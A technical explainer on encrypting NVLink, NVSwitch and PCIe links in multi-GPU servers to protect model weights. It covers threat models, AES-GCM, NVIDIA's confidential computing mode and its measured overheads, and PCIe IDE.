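# Encrypting NVLink, NVSwitch and PCIe links at training-scale bandwidth

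## How GPUs are wired together and who could read the wires

Link encryption protects data as it travels between chips. The sending chip scrambles the data and the receiving chip unscrambles it, so anyone who taps the wire between them can't read it. In AI hardware, the data most worth protecting is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A large model is too big for one GPU (graphics processing unit, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI), so its developers divide the weights into shards and give one to each GPU. The GPUs then exchange data constantly over links that carry hundreds of gigabytes or even terabytes per second. If encryption can't keep up with the links, the GPUs sit idle while they wait for data.

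Companies often run models on machines that somebody else owns and repairs. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that without special protection, the operator of such a machine can read the model's weights, which are in plaintext in main memory and on the links.

### An eight-GPU server

The usual building block is a server with eight GPUs. NVIDIA's own version for its Blackwell generation of chips is the DGX B200. According to NVIDIA's hardware guide, it has two 56-core Intel processors, 2 TB of system memory, eight B200 GPUs, two NVSwitch chips and eight network cards for traffic to other servers. The Intel processors are the host, which runs the operating system, reads the model from storage and sends commands to the GPUs.

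A GPU package holds a processor die and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store the model's weights while it runs. Blackwell has two dies, and NVIDIA quotes 10 TB/s for the connection between them. A newer Rubin package has eight HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. The wires between the die and HBM never leave the package.

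PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices, connects the GPUs and network cards to the host processors. Vultr's *Hardware Overview*, a cloud company's description of one B200 server, shows GPUs 0 to 3 attached to one processor and GPUs 4 to 7 to the other.

NVLink is NVIDIA's link between GPUs and is many times faster than PCIe. In these servers, each GPU sends its NVLink traffic to the NVSwitch chips, which route it so that any GPU can reach any other at full speed. Vultr's listing shows 18 bonded NVLinks between every pair of GPUs. NVIDIA's *Core Components* lists two NVSwitch chips in the DGX B200 and four in servers of the older Hopper generation.

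Some of these connections are copper traces inside a circuit board and others are cables, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to tap them. The NVIDIA HGX platform, the GPU half of such a server, puts all eight GPUs on a single baseboard, so NVLink runs through board traces. The DGX B200 keeps its host processors in a motherboard tray and its GPUs in a separate tray, so the PCIe path between them passes through connectors. Network traffic travels through internal cables from the network cards to ports on the server's rear panel, and NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* specifies fibre from there to the network switches.

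Larger systems join 72 GPUs in one rack, where NVLink leaves the board. According to NVIDIA's documentation, connectors at the back of each tray plug into cable cartridges that run up and down the rack. NVIDIA advertises the trays in its Rubin racks as "cable-free", which in its June 2026 datasheet refers to the inside of the trays.

### How fast the links are

Published NVLink figures are easy to misread because some are for one direction and others are the total for both. A figure of 900 GB/s could be a Hopper GPU's total bandwidth in both directions or a Blackwell GPU's bandwidth in one direction. The table gives figures per GPU.

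| Per GPU | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) | Rubin (72-GPU rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink, both directions added | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| NVLink, one direction | 0.45 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s |
| PCIe, both directions added | 0.128 TB/s | 0.128 TB/s | 0.128 TB/s |
| Network, both directions added | 0.1 TB/s | 0.1 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |

The two-way NVLink figures for Hopper and Blackwell come from NVIDIA's published figures for each generation. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives 450 GB/s for the H100, and Lenovo Press gives 900 GB/s for the B200. Both are exactly half of NVIDIA's numbers, so they evidently count one direction. Lenovo also lists the B200's HBM bandwidth as 7.7 TB/s, slightly below the 8 TB/s per GPU implied by NVIDIA's figure of 64 TB/s for eight GPUs.

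The figures in the Rubin column are recent. In *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, Amir (2026) reported at the end of October that NVIDIA had edited the specifications. NVIDIA cut HBM bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. The current NVIDIA product page lists the lower numbers, but many documents from earlier in 2026 still show the higher ones. HBM bandwidth fell further in the eight-GPU Rubin server, from a total of 176 TB/s to 130 TB/s, which leaves about 16 TB/s per GPU.

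The 128 GB/s figure for PCIe is the sum of 64 GB/s in each direction over sixteen fifth-generation lanes. Real transfers come close to the one-way rate. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports a speed of 55.7 GB/s for copying data from host memory to a Blackwell GPU with encryption off. Both sets of Blackwell measurements, published in June 2026, come from companies with a stake in the technology. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, sells confidential computing, and Asad and Grunseid work at a company called Confidential.ai. Verma and Drean found earlier public measurements for Hopper but none for Blackwell. Rubin keeps a fifth-generation PCIe interface, according to ServeTheHome's coverage of a conference talk, but in the 72-GPU rack each pair of GPUs also has a much faster chip-to-chip link to its host processor,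 rated at 1.8 TB/s.

On Blackwell, then, NVLink has 14 times the bandwidth of PCIe. Encryption that is tolerable on PCIe can be hopeless on NVLink.

### What the GPUs send each other

GPUs that share a model mostly communicate in collectives, steps in which every GPU in a group contributes data and receives a result.

An all-reduce adds up the numbers that the GPUs hold and gives every GPU the total. If four GPUs hold 1, 2, 3 and 4, each ends up with 10. In practice, each holds millions of numbers, and the GPUs add them position by position. In the common ring method, every GPU passes data to its neighbour. With $N$ GPUs, each sends $2(N-1)/N$ bytes for every byte of the result, or 1.75 bytes when there are eight GPUs.

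An all-gather copies data between GPUs without doing any arithmetic on it. Each GPU starts with one piece and ends with all of them, so GPUs holding A, B, C and D all finish with ABCD. On a ring of eight GPUs, each one sends 0.875 bytes for every byte of the assembled result.

How often these steps occur depends on how the developers split the work. Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer across GPUs. To multiply a matrix $W$ by a vector $x$ on two GPUs, one GPU can compute $W_1x_1$ with its half of the columns while the other computes $W_2x_2$, and an all-reduce then adds the two partial answers. This happens in every layer, so tensor parallelism loads NVLink heavily.

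Data parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a different portion of the training examples. Each copy of the model computes a change to its weights, and an all-reduce combines these changes once per training step. A common variant saves memory by storing only a shard of the weights on each GPU and using an all-gather to assemble each layer just before the GPUs use it, so the weights themselves travel over the links.

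Expert parallelism suits models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Different GPUs hold different experts, so each token's intermediate results travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the experts' outputs travel back.

### Who may see plaintext

The trust boundary encloses the components that may see data in plaintext. In an ordinary server, it includes almost everything, even the operator's software. Confidential computing uses hardware features to shrink this boundary. Early versions protected computation inside the CPU package and encrypted whatever the CPU kept in system memory, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). NVIDIA extended confidential computing to GPUs with Hopper.

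On the processor side, the unit of protection is the confidential virtual machine, or CVM. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others under the control of a program called the hypervisor. Normally the hypervisor can read everything inside the virtual machine. The processor encrypts a CVM's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host operating system never hold, and it detects attempts to corrupt that memory or replay old contents. Asad and Grunseid used Intel's version, TDX, as did Verma and Drean.

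Attestation lets a customer check that a distant machine is a CVM with a genuine GPU in the right mode. At launch, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and puts it in a report signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU also produces a signed report. The customer's server compares both reports with the values it expects and sends the key that unlocks the weights only if they match.

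Verma and Drean put the boundary at the edge of the die and assume that an attacker with access to the host can read and write everything outside it. However, they also describe HBM as an exception, since it sits beside the die and its contents stay in plaintext. In practice, the boundary on the GPU side is therefore the package. Asad and Grunseid list GPU memory among the encrypted places, but they measured speed and did not audit any security properties, so Verma and Drean's more specific account is the better source.

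### Four attackers

The weakest attacker worth considering is another tenant, a customer who rents a virtual machine or some of the GPUs on the same server. The tenant controls no shared equipment and depends on mistakes, such as a switch that delivers traffic to the wrong GPU or memory that nobody wiped between customers.

An attacker who controls the host software is a stronger opponent. Host software includes the hypervisor, the host operating system and the firmware of the management controller, a small separate computer through which administrators run the server remotely. The attacker, who might be a dishonest employee or a remote intruder, can read any memory that the processor does not protect and can reconfigure devices without touching the machine.

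A technician with physical access could use a bus recorder, a device that sits between a component and its connector, or replaces a cable, and copies the signals passing through. PCIe recorders are sold commercially because engineers use them for debugging. NVLink is harder to record because it is proprietary and faster, but defenders should not assume that this would stop a skilled team with a budget. Recorders are easier to attach at connectors and cables than to a trace buried in a circuit board.

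The last attacker is a state that can open chips. It can strip away the packaging, probe the wires between the die and the HBM, or try to extract keys from the silicon. Link encryption begins and ends inside the package, so an attacker who can work there can bypass it.

Asad and Grunseid's account of who can read unprotected data names the hypervisor, the host operating system, other tenants and people with physical access, without separating the technician from the laboratory. The two need separating because encryption on a wire can defeat a recorder completely and do nothing about a probe. (Which of these attackers NVIDIA undertakes to stop is a different matter from which of them exist.)

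### How AES-GCM protects a message

The cipher on these links is AES-GCM. It takes a message, a secret key that both ends share, and a nonce, which is a number the sender must never use twice with the same key. It produces a ciphertext the same length as the message and a tag, which is a 16-byte checksum that nobody can compute without the key.

Suppose the message is one weight, stored as the byte 01101000. AES turns the key and the nonce into a stream of random-looking bits called the keystream. Say that it starts 11010110. The sender compares message and keystream bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, an operation called XOR:

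- message: 01101000
- keystream: 11010110
- ciphertext: 10111110

The receiver has the same key and nonce, generates the same keystream, applies XOR to the ciphertext and gets 01101000 back.

So far nothing prevents tampering. An attacker who flips one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the weight. This is what the tag is for. For a message that fits in a single 16-byte block, with ciphertext $C$, the tag is

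$$T = C\cdot H^2 \oplus L\cdot H \oplus S$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR, $H$ is a secret value that depends only on the key, $L$ encodes the message's length, and $S$ is a mask that AES derives from the key and the nonce. (The multiplication is a special one for 128-bit blocks.) The receiver recomputes $T$ and discards the message if the result differs from the tag that arrived.

If the sender mistakenly encrypts a second weight, 01100001, under the same nonce, the keystream is the same and the ciphertext is 10110111. An eavesdropper who XORs the two ciphertexts gets 00001001. The keystream cancels out, leaving the XOR of the two weights, so an eavesdropper who knows or guesses one weight can compute the other.

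The tags also fail, because the mask $S$ is the same for both messages and cancels in the same way, leaving $T_1 \oplus T_2 = (C_1 \oplus C_2)\cdot H^2$. The attacker can read every term except $H$ from the wire, and so can solve for $H$. Since $H$ depends on the key, not the nonce, the attacker can then alter any other message intercepted under that key and attach a valid tag.

Senders usually avoid repeating a nonce by numbering their messages and using each number as the nonce. A fast link needs a large counter. If a Blackwell GPU sent 900 GB/s in 256-byte packets, each with its own nonce, it would use 3.5 billion nonces per second. A 32-bit counter would start repeating after 1.2 seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last about 166 years. The two ends must also agree on a new key whenever the counter restarts, for example after a reboot.

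### Why software cannot encrypt NVLink

A program on the host can run AES-GCM, and modern processors have special instructions for it. With those instructions in use, Asad and Grunseid found that one core of a recent Intel server processor tops out near 13.9 GB/s. A Blackwell GPU can send 900 GB/s over NVLink in one direction:

$$900 \div 13.9 \approx 65 \text{ cores per GPU}$$

Eight GPUs would need about 518 cores for encryption alone, and the DGX B200 has 112. Decrypting the same traffic on arrival would take about as many again, bringing the total above 1,000. Even this total assumes that the cores do nothing else and never slow each other down. A Rubin GPU sending 1.5 TB/s in one direction would need 108 cores of the same speed, while NVIDIA's Vera host processor has 88 cores for every two GPUs.

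No number of CPU cores would be enough, because NVLink traffic never passes through the host. To reach the CPU, the data would have to leave the GPU over PCIe at 64 GB/s each way, which would cut the bandwidth by more than nine tenths even before encryption. Running AES-GCM on the GPU's own arithmetic units would avoid this detour, but those units lack the AES instructions that CPU cores have, and any time they spent on encryption would reduce the time they spend on the model.

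NVLink encryption therefore has to happen in dedicated circuits at the ends of the link. PCIe is slow enough that CPU cores could also do the encryption. By the same division, 64 GB/s would take about five cores per GPU, which is a lot but feasible.

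## Software encryption between CPU and GPU

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode (CC mode) uses the host's CPU cores to encrypt and decrypt PCIe traffic. Software in the confidential virtual machine (CVM) encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, where circuits decrypt it. The GPU encrypts the data it sends back, and the CVM decrypts it.

NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret. The most detailed public account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to log what passed through them. They used a server with AMD processors and eight H100 GPUs, and attached one GPU to a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

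### Agreeing on keys

When a CVM starts, its driver and the GPU have no shared secret, and the host controls the memory and wires that carry everything they send each other. They use SPDM, a standard protocol by which a device proves its identity and agrees on session keys. The GPU System Processor (GSP), a small control processor that starts up the GPU and manages its resources, handles this exchange on the GPU's side.

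The driver and the GPU use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to agree on a shared secret, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). In a toy version, both publicly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. The driver secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder of $3^6$ divided by 17, which is 15. The GPU secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of $3^7$ divided by 17, which is 11. The driver then computes $11^6$, the GPU computes $15^7$, and both get a remainder of 8 when they divide by 17. An eavesdropper sees 3, 17, 15 and 11 but not the 8. Anyone could find the 8 by trial and error with numbers this small, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

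The exchange alone doesn't show who is at the other end, so a malicious hypervisor could intercept it and agree on one key with the driver and another with the GPU. To prevent this, the GPU has to prove its identity using a key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip during manufacturing.

The driver and an H100 derive 44 keys from the shared secret. The copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory, use 32 of them. Each of the eight logical copy engines has four keys, because the two directions use different keys, and so do ordinary programs and operating-system drivers. The GSP has six keys, and SEC2, a separate security processor, has the other six.

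Each direction has its own key, because if both ends used one key and numbered their messages from 1, they would repeat each other's nonces.

### From CVM memory to HBM

When a program in the CVM copies a block of weights to the GPU, the GPU can't fetch the block directly, because the host processor stops devices from reading a CVM's private memory.

CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, encrypts the weights with AES-GCM under one of the copy-engine keys. Asad and Grunseid found that CUDA uses OpenSSL, a common open-source cryptography library, for this work. As a GPU sent 8.44 GiB back to the CVM, they counted 17,505 OpenSSL decryption calls, or about 517 KB per call. If CUDA uses the same chunk size when sending data to the GPU, it splits a gigabyte of weights into about 1,900 chunks.

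CUDA then places each encrypted chunk and its tag in the bounce buffer, an area of host memory that the CVM shares with the outside. The hypervisor can read or overwrite this area, but it sees only ciphertext. One of the GPU's copy engines reads the chunk over PCIe, so a bus recorder on that link also captures ciphertext.

The copy engine checks the tag, decrypts the chunk and writes the weights to the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's HBM. It keeps its own nonce count instead of relying on the nonce that comes with a message, so if an attacker resends an old chunk, the nonces don't match and the tag check fails.

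The weights are now in plaintext in HBM, where only access controls protect them. In an ordinary server, the host can read GPU memory and control registers through windows in the PCIe address space. CC mode closes the window onto protected memory and hides most of the registers. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the register window of an H100. With CC mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 positions returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't publish what these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them matter.

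Gu and colleagues inferred part of this account because CUDA's code is closed. They observed CUDA fetching the copy-engine keys and calling OpenSSL, but couldn't observe it passing the weights to a copy engine. NVIDIA's published description of the bounce buffer is consistent with their account.

### From the driver to the control processor

The driver's commands to the GSP, such as those to set aside memory, also go through shared host memory. The driver encrypts the body of the command in private memory and attaches a header with a sequence number and a tag. It copies both to a command queue that the host can read. The GSP fetches, checks, decrypts and carries out the command. It then encrypts its reply under a different key and puts it in a status queue.

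The message headers and the pointers that mark the next message stay in plaintext. Gu and colleagues showed how a malicious host could find them. The message queues come with a table of memory addresses whose first entry is the table's own address. The host can scan memory page by page until it finds a page that begins with its own address, then follow the table to every message.

The host can't read the commands the driver sends to the GSP, but it can see when they are sent, and a message's length can reveal its type. By changing the pointers, the host may also be able to make the GSP skip commands or run them out of order. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting these fields too.

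The study examined six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU. CUDA and unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically, have separate keys but use the same GPU engines, so the table gives one combined count of their keys.

| Traffic | GPU engine | Keys | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver commands and replies | GSP | 2 | Headers and queue pointers |
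| Small copies by the driver | GSP | 2 | Rough size, from the time they take |
| Reports of memory faults | GSP | 2 | When a fault occurs |
| Commands to wipe memory | SEC2 | 2 | The commands, and the signals that they have finished |
| Commands that set up secure queues | SEC2 | 4 | Queue pointers and completion signals |
| Bulk data and most unified-memory commands | Copy engines | 32 | Nothing found for unified memory; unknown for CUDA |

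The host can read the wiping commands but can't alter them, because they are signed. The signal that the wipe has finished is unprotected, because SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it. None of the leaks exposes weights directly.

### How fast the copies are

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured copying speeds on three GPUs with CC mode off and on, using Intel's TDX for the CVM. They work at Phala, another company that sells confidential computing. Their figures for the B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, come from single runs. The table also includes Asad and Grunseid's figures for the B200. All the figures are for copies from host memory to one GPU.

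| GPU | CC mode off | CC mode on, one context | CC mode on, many contexts or processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (Hopper) | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s | no figure |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 51.6 GB/s | 10.2 GB/s, or 3.5 GB/s in another test | no figure |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | 34.2 GB/s |
| RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell) | 56.6 GB/s | about 11.6 GB/s | about 35 GB/s |

A context is a program's private workspace on the GPU. Most programs use one context and put their work into several streams, which are queues that the GPU can normally process at the same time.

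With one context, CC mode cuts the speed by about four fifths. The result is nearly the same on all four GPUs, even though they differ greatly in computing power, so the limit probably lies in the encrypted path.

The two B200 figures come from different tests in the same paper, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. Yin and Wang's results have a similar mismatch. One of their tests on the RTX Pro 6000 reached only 5 GB/s in a single context, less than half the figure in the table. The likely cause is how each test program stores its data on the host. Fast GPU copies normally rely on pinned memory, which the operating system doesn't move. NVIDIA (2025) says in its August release notes that CC mode doesn't allow the calls that pin existing memory, so a test written around pinned memory may take a slower path.

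### What limits the speed

Asad and Grunseid timed copies of different sizes on a B200. The third column below follows from their speeds.

| Size of copy | Speed | Time per copy | Share of one CPU core spent on encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s | 32 µs | 9% |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s | 35 µs | 9% |
| 256 KB | 4.93 GB/s | 53 µs | 28% |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s | 145 µs | 50% |
| 16 MB | 9.41 GB/s | 1,780 µs | 75% |
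| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s | 6,960 µs | 77% |

A simple formula fits every row to within about 7%:

$$\text{time} = 30\ \mu\text{s} + \frac{\text{size}}{9.7\ \text{GB/s}}$$

Small copies are slow because each has a fixed overhead of 30 µs, so a 64 KB copy takes barely longer than a 4 KB one. Encryption accounts for only about 3 µs of that overhead, so a faster cipher would hardly help. Some of the rest is present even with CC mode off. On the B300, Yin and Wang found that copying 32 bytes back from the GPU took 17 µs with CC mode off and 40 µs with it on.

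Encryption matters much more for large copies. At 64 MB, it keeps one core busy 77% of the time. If encryption took no time and nothing else changed, copy speed would rise from 9.6 to about 42 GB/s.

This seems to contradict Yin and Wang, who argue that the speed of the cipher isn't the limit. When they turned off the processor's AES instructions and the related instructions for computing tags, total bandwidth in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, which confirms that the CPU does the encryption. Turning off only the wider versions of these instructions, which process several blocks at once, reduced bandwidth by just 3.4%.

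However, 40.4 GB/s is far more than one context can carry, so this test presumably used several contexts and spread the encryption over several cores. Both results make sense if each context encrypts on one core at a time. A single context would then transfer data roughly as fast as one core can encrypt it, while a program with many contexts would use many cores and be limited by something else.

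Asad and Grunseid also found that extra CPU threads don't speed up copying to the GPU. Throughput was 10.2 GB/s with either one or four threads, and fell to 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. They concluded that each GPU's secure session runs on a single core, and that the only way to speed up encryption is to use more GPUs.

That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on tests of only one context. On an RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang increased total throughput from about 5 to 35 GB/s by using 24 contexts. One core encrypts 13.9 GB/s, so at least three cores must have been encrypting data for the same GPU.

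With CC mode on, sixteen streams copying 32 bytes each took 39 µs per copy, almost the same as one stream. With CC mode off, going from one stream to sixteen cut the time per copy from 17 to 13 µs.

Yin and Wang attribute this to secure copy channels, the encrypted routes through the GPU's copy engines. They argue that all the streams in a context share a small pool of channels and have to take turns. NVIDIA's documents confirm that the channels are scarce. In early release notes for Hopper, NVIDIA limited users to 18 contexts at once because of a system-wide limit on secure copy-engine channels. (The test with 24 contexts shows that the limit is higher on at least some newer systems.)

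A shortage of channels explains why NVIDIA limits the number of contexts, but it doesn't prove that the channels are what slows down a single context. Yin and Wang timed the copies from inside the CVM and couldn't observe the channels. Their results would look the same if CUDA encrypted one chunk at a time for each context. CUDA has a reason to do so, because the GPU keeps its own count for the nonces and messages on a channel must therefore arrive in order.

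Software can hide some of the encryption delay. Yin and Wang describe PipeLLM, an earlier system for Hopper that predicts what data the GPU will need next and encrypts it in advance.

### The disputed 330 microseconds

Yin and Wang also claim that every copy has a fixed set-up time of about 330 µs, but they measured a 32-byte copy that took only 40 µs from start to finish.

The higher figure comes from a B300 running vLLM, a program for serving language models. At each step, vLLM made six small copies to the GPU, each using newly allocated host memory. Turning CC mode on raised the average time for such a copy from 32 to 1,389 µs, or 44 times as long. Copies into GPU memory that vLLM had already allocated took 31 µs with CC mode on, up from 25 µs.

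A fixed overhead of 330 µs is too small to explain the slow copies and too large to explain the fast ones. New memory doesn't seem to be the cause either, because reusing the same memory didn't help.

Setting vLLM to finish each step's copies before it prepares the next step did help. CC mode then added only 0.36 ms per step, so the slow copies had probably spent most of their time waiting behind other copies. If so, the 330 µs figure reflects how busy the path was in one program and isn't a property of the hardware.

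The CPU also has to wait. Programs often request asynchronous copies so they can do other work while the data moves. With CC mode on, PyTorch (the most common library for building AI models) accepts such a request, but the program still stops until the copy is complete.

### The cost of starting work on the GPU

A GPU program consists of many small routines called kernels, and the CPU has to launch each one. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 µs per launch on a B200 with CC mode off and 15.7 µs with it on. Waiting for the GPU to finish took the same time either way. In a CVM with all eight GPUs, a launch took about 31 µs.

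To see how this adds up, they wrote a test program called cc_probe that imitates a language model producing text. Each step has about 181 launches, mostly matrix multiplications, and ends by copying a result back to the CPU. They ran it in eager mode, where the CPU launches every kernel separately, and with a CUDA graph, where the program records the whole sequence once and then starts it with a single launch.

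| Time per step | CC mode off | CC mode on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 |
| CUDA graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

The GPU does the same arithmetic in all four cases, so nearly all of the slowdown comes from the launches. Asad and Grunseid propose estimating the added time per step as the number of launches multiplied by 12 µs, which they call a floor. For the eager test, this gives about 2,200 µs, but the actual increase was 3,714 µs, or 20.5 µs per launch, so the rule is best used as a lower bound.

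The rule worked better for vLLM, where the added time was 2,280 µs per step. At 12 µs per launch, that is 190 launches, close to the expected figure of about 185. vLLM also uses CUDA graphs, but it splits them at every attention layer, so it still needs many launches.

It isn't clear why a launch takes longer in CC mode. Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to the encrypted command queue to the GSP, based on traces of calls from CUDA to the driver. Gu and colleagues found that the GSP exchanges messages only with the main driver, and that CUDA rarely calls this driver after setting up its own queues. Ordinary launches therefore probably don't go through the GSP, although the two teams used different GPUs and driver versions.

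For unified memory, the driver normally writes a list of instructions in memory and tells the GPU where to find it. In CC mode, the driver encrypts the list and leaves it in the bounce buffer. A short routine already in protected GPU memory decrypts a second routine, which decrypts the list and starts it on another copy engine. If CUDA launches kernels in a similar way, the several extra steps in each launch could account for the delay.

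### Loading a model

A model's weights must pass through the bounce buffer every time the model loads. Yin and Wang timed the loading of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with 59 GiB of weights, on a B300 with CC mode on. The speeds in the last column are the model's size divided by the loading time.

| Loading method | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default loader | 287.1 s | 0.2 GB/s |
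| Default file format, eight threads | 56.8 s | 1.1 GB/s |
| fastsafetensors, a faster loader | 36.3 s | 1.7 GB/s |
| The same, with eight reusable contexts | 20.0 s | 3.2 GB/s |
| The same, with contexts created in advance | 8.4 s | 7.6 GB/s |

The best method divides the weights among eight contexts, which encrypt and copy their shares in parallel. It then moves the weights within the GPU to where vLLM expects them. In CC mode, creating eight contexts took 5.2 seconds and removing them took 3.9 seconds, so a version that created new contexts for every file took 254 seconds.

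Loading time fell from 287 to 8.4 seconds with a faster loader, and CC mode was on in both cases. Yin and Wang give no loading times with CC mode off, so their figures don't show how much time encryption adds.

Encryption can't have been the main reason the default loader was slow. The loader averaged 0.2 GB/s on a path that can carry 11.3 GB/s in a single context, enough to load the model in under six seconds. It took almost exactly as long on the RTX Pro 6000, and Yin and Wang attribute most of the delay to its software. Even their best result, 8.4 seconds, is slower than one context can manage with large copies, and it excludes the time to create the contexts, which happens before loading starts.

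### Replacing keys

A long-running CVM should replace its keys periodically (key rotation), partly because the nonces eventually run out. NVIDIA warns in its August 2025 release notes that this can crash applications on Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode, in which one CVM controls all eight GPUs.

The nonces are 96 bits long. A message counter using all 96 bits would take far longer than the age of the universe to run out, so the counter must be shorter. Channels on the same copy engine share keys but have separate counters, so some of the bits presumably identify the channel. The release notes don't give the counter's length, but if it were 32 bits, a channel sending 517 KB chunks at 10 GB/s would exhaust it in about two and a half days.

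The other reason is that an attacker who records more ciphertext under one key has a better chance of learning something from it. For AES-GCM this risk grows slowly. A year of traffic at 10 GB/s comes to about $2\times10^{16}$ blocks of 16 bytes. By the standard formula, $q^2/2^{129}$ for $q$ blocks, an eavesdropper would have less than a one-in-a-million advantage in telling the ciphertext from random noise. That advantage is far too small to reveal any weights, but it is larger than cautious designers like to allow.

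NVIDIA's documents conflict on whether its software rotates keys. In their August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that it replaces keys automatically and that users can adjust the timing. According to the release notes from the same month, key rotation didn't work for Blackwell GPUs in single-GPU mode or for Hopper servers in Protected PCIe mode. The release notes are the better guide because they are more specific and describe a particular version of the software. The white paper's sentence about automatic replacement may be left over from Nertney's earlier editions, which covered only Hopper.

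This may have changed. Yin and Wang, and Asad and Grunseid, used newer drivers in 2026, but neither team tested key rotation. Until NVIDIA confirms that it works on Blackwell, operators should assume it doesn't.

The workaround in the release notes is to shut down the CVM and start a new one, which creates new keys. The operator then has to attest the GPU and load the model again. For GPT-OSS-120B on a B300, loading alone takes between 8 seconds and nearly 5 minutes, depending on the loader.

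## Hardware encryption of PCIe packets (IDE)

Encrypting data on CPU cores, as CC mode does, can leave most of a PCIe link's bandwidth unused. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) instead uses circuits at both ends of the link to encrypt packets as they leave and decrypt them as they arrive. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs, names IDE as a way to avoid the overhead of Hopper's bounce buffer. The Blackwell server that Asad and Grunseid tested still used a bounce buffer.

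PCI-SIG, the industry group that publishes the PCIe standard, added IDE to version 5.0 in late 2020 and to version 6.0 in early 2022 (Neustadter, *Protecting Data over PCIe & CXL in Cloud Computing*, 2022). IDE is optional, so a PCIe 5.0 device may not have it.

### What is in a packet

PCIe hardware splits a large copy into packets, each carrying perhaps 256 bytes of data. A header before the data gives the type of packet (a write to memory, for example), the address, the length and the sender. The header takes 16 bytes for a write to a 64-bit address, according to Intel's documentation for its PCIe circuits. IDE adds a prefix before the header and an authentication tag after the data.

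| Part of the packet | Size | Purpose | Protection under IDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing and sequence number | 4 bytes | Marks the start and numbers the packet on this link | None |
| IDE prefix | 4 bytes | Identifies the keys and carries a packet count | Readable, but authenticated |
| Header | 16 bytes | Gives the type, address, length and sender | Readable, but authenticated |
| Data | 256 bytes in this example | Carries weights or other content | Encrypted and authenticated |
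| Tag | 12 bytes | Reveals tampering | Is itself the check |
| Link checksum | 4 bytes | Reveals transmission errors | None |

The framing and link checksum sizes come from a patent document, *Flit-based Packetization*, and apply to PCIe 5.0. The protection in the last column follows *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)*, a 2021 presentation by Intel engineers Makaram and Harriman. CXL is a related standard that runs over the same wires and reuses most of IDE.

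AES-GCM can authenticate data without encrypting it. For a 16-byte header $A$ followed by one 16-byte block of ciphertext $C$, the tag formula gains one term:

$$T = A\cdot H^3 \oplus C\cdot H^2 \oplus L\cdot H \oplus S$$

An attacker who changes the address changes $A$ and can't work out the matching tag without the secret values $H$ and $S$. IDE sends only 12 of the tag's 16 bytes to save space. That still leaves $2^{96}$ possible tags, far too many to guess.

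The IDE circuit sits between the layer that builds packets and the data link layer, which numbers them, adds the link checksum and resends any that arrive damaged. IDE doesn't protect the sequence number or link checksum because the hardware adds them after encryption. It also doesn't cover the small control packets that the data link layer sends, such as acknowledgements. An attacker who tampers with these can stall or break the link but can't change the data unnoticed. Makaram and Harriman exclude such denial of service from the threats that IDE has to stop.

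IDE encrypts each packet before passing it to the data link layer, so when noise damages a packet, the data link layer resends the same ciphertext. An attacker who forces retries therefore never gets two different messages encrypted under one nonce.

### What the headers reveal

Anyone with a bus recorder can still read each packet's type, address, length and timing. Loading the 59 GiB of weights in GPT-OSS-120B would take about 250 million packets of 256 bytes. An eavesdropper could add up the packet lengths to learn the model's size, but not the value of any weight.

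The headers are readable because PCIe switches use the address to decide where to send each packet. Harriman (2021) warned in an Intel patent application, *Stream Routing and IDE Enhancements for PCIe*, that visible addresses expose traffic to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from patterns of activity. He proposed that switches route packets by a number in the IDE prefix instead, so that IDE could encrypt the whole header. The application also describes encrypting only part of the address.

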